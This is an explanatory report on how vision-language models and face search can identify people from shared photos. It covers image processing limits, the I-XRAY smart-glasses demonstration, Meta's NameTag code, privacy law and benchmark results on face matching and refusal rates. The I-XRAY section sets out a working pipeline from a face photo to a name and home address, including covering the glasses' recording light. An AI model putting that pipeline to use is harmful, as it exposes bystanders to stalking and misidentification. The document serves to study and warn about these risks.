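# What Vision Models Can Learn About People from Shared Photos: Faces, Text, Tickets, Homes and Schools

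## What a photo can reveal and how models read it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, and people use them to translate menus, sort receipts or describe a scene to someone who cannot see it. These models can also analyze photos that people post for their friends. Such photos often contain an incidental identifier, a detail that helps identify someone although nobody shared the photo for that purpose. A patient stranger could always spot a crest on a blazer and look it up, but a current model can do much of that work in one request.

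In an invented example, a father photographs his daughter in the kitchen on her first day at a new school and posts the picture for relatives. Her face is in full view and her jumper has a school badge. A parcel lies on the worktop with its label up, and the window behind her looks down on a street with a pharmacy and a church tower. A face search engine, which compares a face with faces collected from web pages, could match hers to other photos of her on the web if it has covered them. The badge identifies the school, and so the town and where she spends her weekdays. The label probably shows a full name, an address and a tracking number. A viewer might work out the street from the view through the window, and perhaps the floor from the angle of the view.

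### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a passport number, can single out one person on its own. A quasi-identifier, such as a school or a street, only narrows the possibilities to a group of people, but a few together may leave only one household. The badge and the view are quasi-identifiers. The face is a direct identifier, and in practice so is a name printed above an address. All four are incidental to the father's purpose in posting, as details of either kind can be.

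The line between direct and indirect identifiers is not firm. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives a person's name as its example of a direct identifier. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places a full name only on the second of four levels of severity, because several people may share it. The top level contains details that identify a person on their own: a recognisable face, a fingerprint, a passport number. The third contains details that matter in combination, such as age, occupation and location cues, and the fourth contains mostly harmless context, such as home interiors.

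The face ranks at the top and does single out one person, but it reveals a name only to someone who has a labelled photo to compare it with. Under the scoring rule for these levels, one detail from a higher level always outweighs any number of details from lower ones. Oddly, this means that an age, a school and a street that together fit only one girl score below a full name that thousands of people share.

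### Metadata and visible content

A photo file also holds metadata, which is data stored beside the picture, often in the EXIF format. It includes the time, the camera model and frequently the GPS position. Anyone with the original file can read the coordinates without looking at the picture, so deleting them is worthwhile. But deleting them doesn't remove details visible in the picture itself, such as a badge, a label or a pharmacy sign.

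Deleting a photo's metadata may make no difference to what a chatbot can answer about it. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to image input for Claude, the model does not parse or receive metadata. OpenAI also tells developers that its models do not process file names or metadata. If one of these models names the town in a photo sent through the ordinary image input, the answer therefore comes from the pixels and the prompt.

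*Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts GPS data and visible location clues in separate categories, treats the visible clues as less precise, and ranks them lower. That is fair for a skyline, but a house number beside a street sign can be as precise as GPS data.

### From pixels to an answer

The service first shrinks the picture if it exceeds a size limit, then cuts it into a grid of square patches. For Claude, each patch measures 28 by 28 pixels and counts as one visual token, so an image uses ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A phone photo of 4000 by 3000 pixels would need 143 × 108 = 15,444 of Claude's tokens, but the limit for its newer models is 4,784. The service therefore reduces the photo to 2212 by 1659 pixels, and every letter on the parcel label loses about 45% of its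 height before the model receives the image.

A network called the vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and mixes in information from the other patches, so the vector for a patch of gold thread also reflects the badge around it. A projection step converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the prompt as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. In the usual design, the encoder covers the whole scene whatever the question is, so the label is still available for a second question even if the first was about the girl's haircut.

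Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, treat these steps as a causal chain and look for where detail is lost. Shrinking an image permanently discards detail, and a patch border may cut through what remains. When an image produces very many tokens, the language model's attention can spread too thinly over the empty parts. Schild and de Melo also enlarged images by interpolation, which adds pixels but no information. Several models answered better at 1.5 times the original size and then worse as the images grew further, so more pixels do not guarantee a better reading.

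### Resolution, zooming and search

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested how small text can be for vision models to read it. They gave seven current models random five-character codes in ten sizes, printed on blank images of four different dimensions, and recorded the capital-letter height at which a model read the whole code correctly half the time. The table gives some of their results at each service's default setting, in pixels of the original image.

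| Model | 1024 × 768 image | 4096 × 3072 image | 8000 × 6000 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

The middle column is close to an ordinary phone photo. With a typical phone's main camera, capitals 3 millimetres high are roughly 9 pixels tall in a photo taken from one metre away, and half that from two. Most of these models could therefore read the parcel label if it lay near the camera, but might not be able to if it were across the kitchen. Real labels are harder to read than the test codes, which were black on white and marked with a red ring.

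The number of tokens used to represent an image matters as much as the sharpness of the original. *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, averages 47.9 on five text-heavy benchmarks with 98 tokens per image and 81.8 with 392.

Cropping gets around the limit because a small region sent as its own image keeps its pixels. Vohra and Xu tested Claude and Gemini models on 601 questions about small details in real photos. Adding up to nine enlarged tiles raised the models' accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. On photos that Claude had already received at full size, the tiles still raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Among the questions a model got right only with tiles, the two Gemini models had given a confident wrong answer from the whole photo 43% to 48% of the time, compared with at most 9% for the two Claude models.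 In the kitchen photo, an error like that could produce a wrong house number and send a stranger to the neighbours.

Current systems crop images themselves. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a loop in which Google's model writes and runs code to crop an image, adds the crop to its context and looks again. Google reported a gain of 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. In January 2026, it was still exploring web and reverse image search as additional tools. OpenAI had already trained o3 and o4-mini to crop, zoom and rotate images while reasoning, and to combine this with web search.

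Searching goes further than zooming because it can add information that the photo never contained. A model that zooms in on the father's photo recovers only detail that was already there. If it also searches for the words on the badge, it can find the school's address and term dates.

### Reading, matching, inferring and recalling

Reading the address off the label is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns text in an image into machine-readable characters and needs little more than legible letters. Matching the girl's face requires a second photo of her. Working out the street from the view through the window is geolocation. The model uses general knowledge of buildings, road markings, plants and shop names to estimate the location, and the estimate may well be wrong. In recall, the model gives a name or a fact because its training data contained it, as when it recognises a head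 of state. It cannot recall the name of a girl who never appeared in that data.

An outsider often cannot tell how a model worked out where a photo was taken. A model that names the right town may have read the pharmacy's sign, inferred the location from the brickwork, or been trained on many tourist photos of the church tower. Covering the sign would prevent only the first of these. Keeping a family out of the training data would not guarantee its privacy either. Tsaprazlis and colleagues note that earlier work found that language models deduce private traits from indirect cues without having memorised them.

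Face matching usually runs on a specialised network. It takes the cropped face and computes a face embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) built so that photos of the same person give similar lists. One common training method uses three photos at a time: two of the same person, *a* and *p*, and one of somebody else, *n*. Training adjusts the network until

d(*a*, *p*) + m < d(*a*, *n*)

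where d is the distance between two lists and m is a safety margin. Over a great many such triples the network learns to discount lighting, pose and haircut. It then works on people it never met in training, which sets matching apart from recall. Comparing two faces has become a matter of measuring one distance, and a computer can do that against millions of stored lists.

A VLM's image vectors come from a different kind of training, which aims for correct text about whole scenes. One photo yields hundreds or thousands of these vectors, and only some cover the face. Those may well support the description "a girl of about eight with a brown fringe", but the training doesn't require two photos of the same girl to lie closer together than photos of two similar girls. A VLM can still compare a few faces in one prompt, but its general representation is a poor index for finding one face among millions.

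### Recognising, extracting and linking

A model may recognise that the parcel label contains an address, extract the address with every character right, or help with linkage, which means connecting the address to a record about the same person in another source. A model that succeeds at one of these may still fail at the next.

Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, tested only recognition. They used 8,000 photos from VISPR, a 2017 collection of Flickr images that human annotators had marked for private attributes ranging from hair colour to signatures. Three small open models labelled each of 67 attributes as present or absent in each photo. The models rarely missed an attribute that the annotators had marked, but often reported additional ones.

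Of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best on 64 of the 67 attributes. Its F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.6 on 55 attributes and 0.6 or lower on the other 12. Gemma-3-4b scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on 57. The three models agreed with one another most about age group, gender, hair colour, the presence of spectators and partly visible faces, none of which involves documents or addresses.

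Some of the false alarms were correct detections that the annotators had missed. For each of those five attributes, Hrynenko and colleagues rechecked 50 photos where all three models had marked the attribute present and the human annotator had marked it absent. The models were right in 70% of the photos for spectators and 64% for age group, but only 18% for gender, where statues, drawings and dolls had led to false detections. The scores therefore somewhat understate the models' performance, more for some attributes than for others.

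These models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's leading models perform. But larger models are uneven too. On 65 photos that people had also labelled, Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash over-reported most kinds of private detail but under-reported cues to race or ethnicity by about a quarter.

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests both extraction and linking. To test linking without exposing anyone, it uses 40 invented people with ten images each. Its separate tests on single images show that one model can be better than another at recognising identifiers but worse at extracting private details. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.775 for recognising direct identifiers and 0.431 for extracting private details exactly, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.377 and 0.532.

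On the linking tasks, which included deciding whether several images and documents belonged to one person, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.874 and GPT-5 scored 0.459. Much of the gap is due to refusals, which counted as failures. GPT-5 refused to answer 45% of the time and was right in 91% of the cases it did answer.

Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning contributes more than perception to the risk to individuals. Their figures only partly support this, because the linking tasks gave the model all the relevant information and did not include searching outside databases. In the kitchen photo example, a person or tool would first have to find the second record.

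## Naming strangers through smart glasses: I-XRAY and NameTag

In September 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, posted a video in which they looked at strangers through camera glasses and received the strangers' names and home addresses on a phone. Their system, I-XRAY, carried out the step that the linking tests by Sun and colleagues left out: it searched for the outside record itself. The press took up the story in October, and by the middle of that month the clip had more than 20 million views, as Henkel and Kremer (2024) reported in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*

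### From a face to an address

The students built I-XRAY from products anyone could already buy or use. The glasses, a Ray-Ban model made with Meta, photographed a face without the wearer raising a phone. PimEyes, a face search engine, returned web pages that seemed to show the same person. A language model extracted a name and often an occupation from those pages. People-search databases, which compile public records, then supplied a home address, a phone number and the names of relatives.

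Nguyen and Ardayfio, in *I-XRAY*, the document they published with the video, single out the language model as the part that made full automation possible. Previously somebody had to read the search results and decide which of the names on a page belonged to the face. The model did this reading, but the comparison of faces happened in the search engine. (Whether a chatbot can name a person from a photo by itself is a separate matter.)

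Nguyen and Ardayfio write that a hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have worked as well as the glasses. Meta made the same point in its defence, telling Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the software would work with photos from any camera (*Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?*). They are both right, so the case also concerns photos that people share, since a picture copied from a social media page could have gone into the same search. Glasses also let the wearer photograph people who have posted nothing and do not notice the camera. The students' glasses have a small light that comes on during recording, but *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*, by Belanger, reports that Ardayfio said the students had covered it.

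PimEyes returns links rather than names, but a page that shows someone's face often prints their name beside it. When the company's chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, said "We don't identify people" in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), he was accurate about the output alone. PimEyes has also blocked access from 27 countries over worries that governments could use it to target dissidents, which suggests that its links can identify people.

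PimEyes' rules allow people to search only for themselves, but this did not stop the students. After the video spread, Gobronidze said that PimEyes had banned two accounts related to the project and was investigating six more, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have 'irreversible consequences'*. He added that anyone running such a system on a large scale would need a direct software connection to PimEyes, which the company doesn't offer.

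### What the students showed and what they did not measure

In the video, Ardayfio greets a woman at a subway station by name and suggests that they met through a local foundation. She agrees, although the two are strangers. *Two Students Created Face Recognition Glasses. It Wasn't Hard* (Hill, 2024) describes another encounter, in which Nguyen asked a man on the platform for directions, then returned a few minutes later and praised his work. The man shook his hand, and found out how Nguyen had known about his work a month later, when a friend saw the video. A swindler could gain a stranger's trust the same way with one or two correct facts, and wouldn't need the person's address.

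Reports differ on how quickly I-XRAY works. According to the demonstration video, results take seconds. Biometric Update reports a minute and a half for the whole process, and Context reports just under two minutes to get a name. The students told Context that a company controlling both the camera feed and the face database could do it in about ten seconds.

I-XRAY's accuracy is unknown. ID Tech Wire's *Harvard Students Connect Meta Ray-Bans to PimEyes Face Search, Provoking Privacy Concerns* quotes Ardayfio as saying that the pair had identified "dozens of people". Their document doesn't give the number of people they tried to identify or the share of names and addresses that were correct, and Belanger notes that some of the results were contested. Experiments that link faces to profiles normally report a success rate, whereas a video can omit failed attempts.

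Errors at each step also carry over to the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that the face search finds the right person 90% of the time, the language model then picks the right name 90% of the time, and the people-search database has the right address for that name 80% of the time. The system would then find the correct address in about 65% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). The 80% figure would be much lower for a common name, because the database may list hundreds of people who share it.

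The students wrote the code in four days and spent a month deciding whether to post the video. They did not release the code, but they published instructions for removing personal data from face search engines and people-search sites. Ardayfio argued that the people who now know such a tool exists outnumber those who might abuse it by several orders of magnitude. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because one stalker can do great harm and a warning protects only those who act on it. Gobronidze complained that the students had given malicious people a blueprint. Hill reports that several investors offered to fund further development, but Ardayfio said the pair did not want to commercialise the project.

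Some evidence supports the advice to opt out. I-XRAY failed to identify a reporter from the news site 404 Media who had removed himself from PimEyes. But WYSU (2023) reported that tests of PimEyes have shown that opting out does not always work, and the students conceded that other engines might not offer an opt-out. The students had removed their own home addresses from data broker sites but, according to Hill, did not try to make their faces unsearchable.

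### Why a large search finds the wrong people

A face search engine's stored embeddings form its gallery, and the engine counts a stored face as a match when its distance from the new one falls below a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that fall below it. On average, a search therefore produces

expected false matches = gallery size × false match rate

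With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of one billion faces would return 1,000 false matches. This rate is an illustration, not a measurement of PimEyes. The same rate would be excellent for unlocking a phone, where the software compares the camera image with only one enrolled face.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false matches. To expect only one among a billion faces, the engine needs a false match rate of one in a billion. But a stricter threshold also makes the engine miss more genuine photos of the person, particularly if they are old, blurred or taken from the side.

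Ranking helps more, provided the right person is in the gallery. If the web has twenty clear photos of her, they will usually be closer to the new photo than the thousand lookalikes are, so they will fill the top of the list. If it has none, a lookalike will come first, and its rank won't reveal the mistake. A person who has kept her face off the web can therefore be harder to find but more likely to be given someone else's name.

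A language model or a human reader can also check the text around a photo, discarding a result whose caption gives an impossible age and preferring a name that appears on several pages. That agreement may be misleading, because if one lookalike has thirty photos online, all thirty may match and carry the same wrong name. A city or an employer learned independently of the face is better evidence.

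The formula also treats every pair of strangers as equally easy to confuse, but relatives and people of similar age and ancestry produce more false matches than average. Face recognition has a poor record with darker-skinned people (see Context), which has led to wrongful arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested a man outside his home and held him for about 30 hours because a face search had linked him to a shoplifter on a security video. The police had procedures that should have caught the error, but someone who uses I-XRAY to find a person he is angry with has none, and a false match could send him to the wrong family's home.

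### NameTag in the Meta AI app

Meta's own system for its glasses, known internally as NameTag, uses a much smaller gallery. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was considering whom the glasses should recognise. The possibilities included people the wearer knew through a Meta platform and strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram, but not just anyone, according to MacRumors (2026). Meta said at the time that it was still thinking through its options.

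On 4 June 2026 WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that much of the system was already on customers' phones, inactive, in the Meta AI app. The glasses need the app for key features, and people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. One model detected faces, a second cropped them and a third turned each into a faceprint, another word for a face embedding. The app would then compare the faceprint with those stored on the phone and alert the wearer to a match. It would save unrecognised faces in a folder marked "pending".

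Meta removed nearly all of this the next day. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, had responded to the report by saying that the feature did not exist, and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting ["absolutely dishonest"]. In July, however, Bosworth said on a podcast that NameTag would show the names of people the wearer had already met, if they had introduced themselves or the wearer had asked the glasses to remember them. According to WIRED, a spokesperson said that this would particularly help blind and low-vision people, and that Meta was exploring the idea but was not building a connection to a central database of the world's people.

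Critics objected to NameTag well before the code came to light. In February, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a US advocacy group, asked federal and state authorities to block the feature, warning that wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship and medical clinics. In April it joined more than 70 organisations in demanding that Meta drop NameTag. After the discovery, Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that Meta had created the capacity to turn its customers into "a distributed surveillance machine". Quintin was one of two outside researchers who reproduced key parts of WIRED's analysis. In *VICTORY*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited public pressure for the removal.

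Meta is right that no customer could use NameTag, which WIRED had described as unreleased from the start. Stone's claim that it did not exist is harder to defend, because the second outside researcher, who works under the name Buchodi, got the code to recognise a photo of the philosopher Michel Foucault. It is still unclear whose faces the finished product would recognise. Bosworth's version covers only acquaintances, but the database on the phone was set up to receive updates from Meta, so it could also include people the wearer has never met. Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created the face profiles, how long the app would keep unrecognised faces, or whether those faces would ever reach its servers.

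I-XRAY could search for anyone whose face PimEyes had found on the web, but it had to infer the name from the text around the photo. NameTag could recognise only people with a stored profile, which would supply the name directly. If a phone stores 300 faces and the false match rate is again one in a million, checking one stranger produces 0.0003 false matches on average. But glasses can check everyone who passes, so a commuter who walks past 2,000 strangers a day would get an average of 0.6 false alerts a day, or roughly one every other day. Each false alert would give a stranger the name of an acquaintance.

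That advantage depends on the gallery staying small. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reported that a software licence for a test version of the app allowed up to 10 million face templates. The supplier, Rank One Computing, sells face recognition to police and the US military. There is no evidence that Meta meant to put that many people on one phone, but with 10 million templates, each passer-by would produce ten false matches on average at the same threshold.

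Storing the gallery on a phone also has privacy benefits. The wearer's encounters need not pass through a company's computers, and a search cannot reach the whole web. But for the person being looked at, consent to having a profile is what matters, and the "pending" folder would have held the faces of people who had no profile.

Meta's glasses remain under scrutiny even without NameTag. On 29 October 2026, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked the company how it had assessed the risks to bystanders before selling the glasses, according to Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026). Mangalam (2026) reported in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* that they gave Meta until 25 November to answer.

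### The law on faces and faceprints

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photo of an identifiable person is personal data. Data produced by technical processing of the face, such as a face embedding, is biometric data if it allows or confirms unique identification. The GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Gobronidze told Biometric Update that PimEyes performs photographic analysis and not biometric recognition, but the GDPR definition depends more on what the processing makes possible than on what it is called.

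Belanger suggested that I-XRAY may worry Europeans less because of the consent rule. The rule is strict but difficult to enforce abroad. Gobronidze registered the company that owns PimEyes in Dubai and rented its office in Tbilisi, according to the Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate*. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police, about $33 million under the GDPR. Clearview responded that the authority had no power over it.

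The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity probably wouldn't cover someone using NameTag on the street. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath. Meta would have its own duties under the GDPR if it decided why and how the app processed faces, even if the processing happened on the phone.

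Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. The ban fits a search engine that collects every face it can find, but it fits I-XRAY less well because the students searched an existing database and did not build one. A NameTag database of people whom the wearer had chosen to remember would probably fall outside the ban too. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a database drawn from public Instagram accounts, since Meta would be using photos it already hosts.

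Context reported in 2024 that the United States had no federal law specifically on face recognition, so whether it is legal to identify strangers this way depends on the state. Nguyen told a Harvard class that the pair had broken some companies' terms of service but no law. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog told Hill that Massachusetts does not prohibit identifying people by their faces, although it does forbid recording conversations without consent.

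The students would have been in a weaker legal position in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private entities, including individuals, to inform people in writing and get a written release before collecting a scan of their face geometry. It also lets the people affected sue. Someone wearing the glasses could hardly get a release from a passer-by before scanning her face. Meta paid $650 million to settle a class action brought under the Act by Illinois users over Facebook's photo tagging, and in 2021 it announced that it would delete more than a billion faceprints.

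Courts have disagreed about whether keeping faceprints on the phone protects a company from liability. An Illinois appeals court ruled in 2022 that Apple did not possess Face ID data stored only on users' devices, and a federal judge dismissed a similar case against Samsung in 2024 because the company never received the face data. But another federal judge let a suit over Apple's Photos app go ahead in 2021, reasoning that a company can possess data without having sole control of it. The court certified that case as a class action in June 2026. WIRED concludes that the outcomes have depended on who controls the data and whether the company can ever access it. By that test, Meta seems more likely to be liable for a gallery it can update from its servers than for one that only the user can change.

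Parents from Illinois and California are suing Meta over NameTag and its use of children's photos to train AI models. They filed their proposed class action in September 2026 and want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. The Illinois Act sets those amounts. Meta says the suit is without merit and misrepresents its work. Because NameTag never ran for customers, the parents may have trouble showing that it collected data on anyone's face.

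## What chatbots do when asked who is in a photo

In I-XRAY, PimEyes compared the faces and the language model only read web pages. When someone asks a chatbot who is in a photo, one model has to identify the person by itself. It may recognize that two photos show the same woman without having learned her name, or it may have learned her name in training but refuse to give it. Most tests measure only face matching, knowledge of names or refusal, and a model's score on one poorly predicts its scores on the others.

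### Telling whether two photos show the same person

Researchers usually test face recognition software by having it judge whether two faces belong to the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) gave this test to 27 open models, which anyone can download and run. The faces were cropped, and the models had to answer yes or no. Each dataset in the table supplied 6,000 pairs, half of them showing the same person, so guessing would score about 50%.

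The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model by the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best average, 81.1%. A specialised face network averaged 97.3%.

| Dataset | What makes it hard | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary variety of web photos | 93.3 | 99.8 |
| CFP-FF | Both faces from the front | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| CFP-FP | One face from the front, one in profile | 86.9 | 98.3 |
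| CPLFW | Very different poses | 75.3 | 92.1 |
| CALFW | Different ages | 72.0 | 95.5 |
| AgeDB-30 | Ages 30 years apart | 66.0 | 98.3 |

Qwen2-VL-7B made about 40 times as many mistakes on LFW as the specialised network, although the gap between their scores looks small. Thirteen of the 27 models averaged below 54%, when guessing would score about 50%. Larger models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3%, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 76.6%.

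These scores probably understate what the leading chatbots can do. Dataset licences kept Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from testing commercial models, and the open models they tested are now old. But the scores may be too high for private people, because many of the faces in these datasets belong to celebrities, and a model might recognise an actor in both pictures without comparing them.

A yes or no also doesn't show how sure a model is. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked nine open models for a similarity score from 0 to 100, and dropped one that produced only two different scores. They reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a model accepts strangers as often as it rejects genuine matches. FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned on faces, did best, with 5.1% on the IJB-C dataset and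 29.5% on RFW. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of pictures. IJB-C has about 20 images or video frames per person on average, and averaging over many comparisons reduces the effect of bad guesses. RFW has fewer than four per person, which is closer to the case of a single holiday photo.

None of these models could replace a face search engine. When Öztürk and colleagues set the threshold so that one in a thousand pairs of different people would be wrongly matched, the best model on IJB-C recognised only 26% of the genuine pairs. Searching a gallery of a million faces at that threshold would produce about 1,000 false matches and miss the right person roughly three times in four. It would also be far too slow, since up to 10,000 comparisons between sets of images took about 20 days per model on a high-end graphics processor. A VLM is more useful to someone who already suspects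 who a stranger is and wants to check by comparing two photos. Judging by the RFW results, even the best model would be wrong about three times in ten.

Error rates also differ between groups of people, but the group with the most errors depends on the dataset. On RFW, all eight models did worst on the faces labelled African. FaceLLM-8B's equal error rate was 35.3% on these faces and 21.2% on those labelled Asian. On IJB-C, however, five of the eight models did worst on the faces labelled Caucasian, the reverse of what researchers usually find in specialised systems. Differences between men and women were smaller than those between ethnic groups.

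How the question is asked also seems to matter. When Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel asked Qwen2-VL-7B yes-or-no questions on RFW, it was right on 76.7% of Caucasian pairs and 65.6% of Asian pairs. When Öztürk and colleagues asked the same model for scores, its error rate was lower for Asian faces (24.4%) than for Caucasian ones (34.6%). One likely reason is that the second study calculated each group's error rate at that group's own best threshold, whereas a yes-or-no answer has one threshold built in. The model may be able to tell Asian faces apart fairly well but answer yes too often. Similar error rates across groups don't show that a model is accurate, because guessing would also produce them. Ovis1.5 had the most equal false match rates on RFW, but its overall error rate was 49%, about what guessing would give.

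Matching gets harder when the two pictures come from different kinds of camera. Many security cameras record in near-infrared at night. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested nine open models on pairs of one ordinary photo and one infrared or thermal image. Qwen3-VL-8B had an equal error rate of 2.9% for near-infrared, 12.1% for short-wave infrared and 28.8% for thermal images. A small network adapted to this task had rates of 0%, 0.2% and 5.8%, respectively.

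The 2.9% equal error rate came from a dataset of only 51 people. On a dataset of 725, Qwen3-VL-8B had the same equal error rate, but at a threshold that let through 1% of strangers, the share of genuine pairs it matched fell from 85.7% to 35.1%. Showing the model a matching pair and a non-matching pair beforehand made its near-infrared results worse.

### Where a name comes from

A model can recall a famous person's name without being good at matching faces, because its training data contains so many captioned photos of that person. A private person may appear in that data a few times or not at all, perhaps in group photos with no caption. A chatbot would normally need an outside source, such as face search results, to name them.

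A chatbot can also get the name from the picture without recognising anyone. The name may appear on a conference badge, on the back of a football shirt or in the caption of a screenshot. In the father's kitchen photo, a model could guess the girl's surname from the parcel label while ignoring her face. Context can also narrow things down less directly, as when a company's logo on a lectern suggests that the speaker is its chief executive. But Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in 2023 that a model might correctly recognise someone as a CEO and then give the wrong name, according to The Decoder. The user may not be able to tell whether a name came from a badge, the model's memory or a wrong guess from context.

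*PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' answers depend on a person's fame. It used 200 faces, 50 at each of four levels of online visibility. The high group has globally known people, and the medium group has people such as regional celebrities and academics. The low group has real people whose photos brought up few or no matching pages in Google Lens, and the zero group has AI-generated faces. The researchers asked 18 open models 4,000 questions, 20 about each face, without supplying names.

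Shahariar and colleagues then hand-checked 100 responses from each group to questions about names and birth dates. Seven were correct in the high group, two in the medium group and none in the others. Seven is few for world-famous people, but the sample included refusals and some of the models were tiny. The low group's result is less informative than it looks because the researchers had chosen people with almost no information about them on the web, so they would have had little to check a correct name against.

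### How often models refuse

Across all 20 questions, which ranged from eye colour to passport number, the models in PII-VisBench refused 60.6% of the time for the high group, 62.4% for the medium group, 69.0% for the low group and 66.4% for the AI-generated faces. Refusal rates differed far more between models than between these groups. InternVL3-14B refused at least 94% of the questions at every level, while LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only about a third. Larger models were not always stricter. Qwen3, for example, refused about 71% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 58% with 32 billion.

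Shahariar and colleagues define the disclosure rate as the share of non-refusal answers that a judging model flagged as containing personal information. It averaged 9.1% for the high group, 8.9% for the medium group, 5.3% for the low group and 6.5% for the AI-generated faces. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest rate, 26.4%, and Phi-3.5 the lowest, 0.1%.

The published rates do not quite fit that definition. By the same judge's count, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 85% of the 1,000 questions about the medium group, leaving about 150 answers. A single disclosure among those would be about 0.7%, but the published rate is 0.1%. The rates look more like shares of all questions. If so, part of the fall in disclosures for little-known people is due to the extra refusals.

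When asked for the person's name, the models refused 47.0% of the time for the high group and 76.3% for the low group. Shahariar and colleagues conclude that memorised facts about famous people often override safety training. Failure to recognise some faces may explain part of the pattern just as well. One of their three scoring methods counted phrases such as "I am unable" as refusals, so a model that said it could not recognise a face could appear to be withholding the name for privacy.

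The scoring is generally uncertain. Each method agreed with human labels on roughly nine in ten of 200 sampled responses, but for Qwen2.5-7B and the high group, the refusal rate was 28%, 57% or 82%, depending on which of the three methods was used.

The models refused 90.1% of requests for a social security number and 79.7% of requests for an address, but only 39.8% of questions about race and 13.7% of those about gender. They refused most often when asked for details that a face cannot show, but those refusals still prevent invented answers. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B gave a specific street address for an AI-generated face, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro declined.

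PII-VisBench tested only open models. *Safe-LLaVA*, by Kim and colleagues, includes results for two older commercial models. Its benchmark, PRISM, covers personal traits (age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight), not names. GPT-4o refused every direct question about these traits. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 2.4% of one set of questions and 8.6% of another.

PRISM also prompts models for an open description of the photo and checks whether it reveals the traits. Averaged over the traits, GPT-4o scored 80.1 and Gemini 57.2, with higher scores meaning better protection. On a stricter sentence-level score, they got 36.2 and 4.8. So GPT-4o declined to state a woman's age when asked directly but often revealed such details when asked about the scene. These traits are only quasi-identifiers, but they help a searcher rule out wrong candidates.

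Telling models not to reveal such traits had little effect. Kim and colleagues gave four open models this instruction and questioned them on 250 of the images. Three of the four refused fewer than one question in ten on average. The fourth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refused between 2% and 30%, depending on the set of questions and on which of two AI judges did the scoring. Other researchers have had trouble building on the benchmark because its makers had released only some of the images. *PrivMark* (2026) therefore combined 200 of the released images with 200 from elsewhere to test the same five traits.

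Refusals are also inconsistent, and a model that declines a request on one occasion may grant it on another.

### What the developers say

Anthropic has the plainest rule, stating in its developer guide that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The sentence makes no exception for public figures and does not distinguish between recognising a face and reading a name badge.

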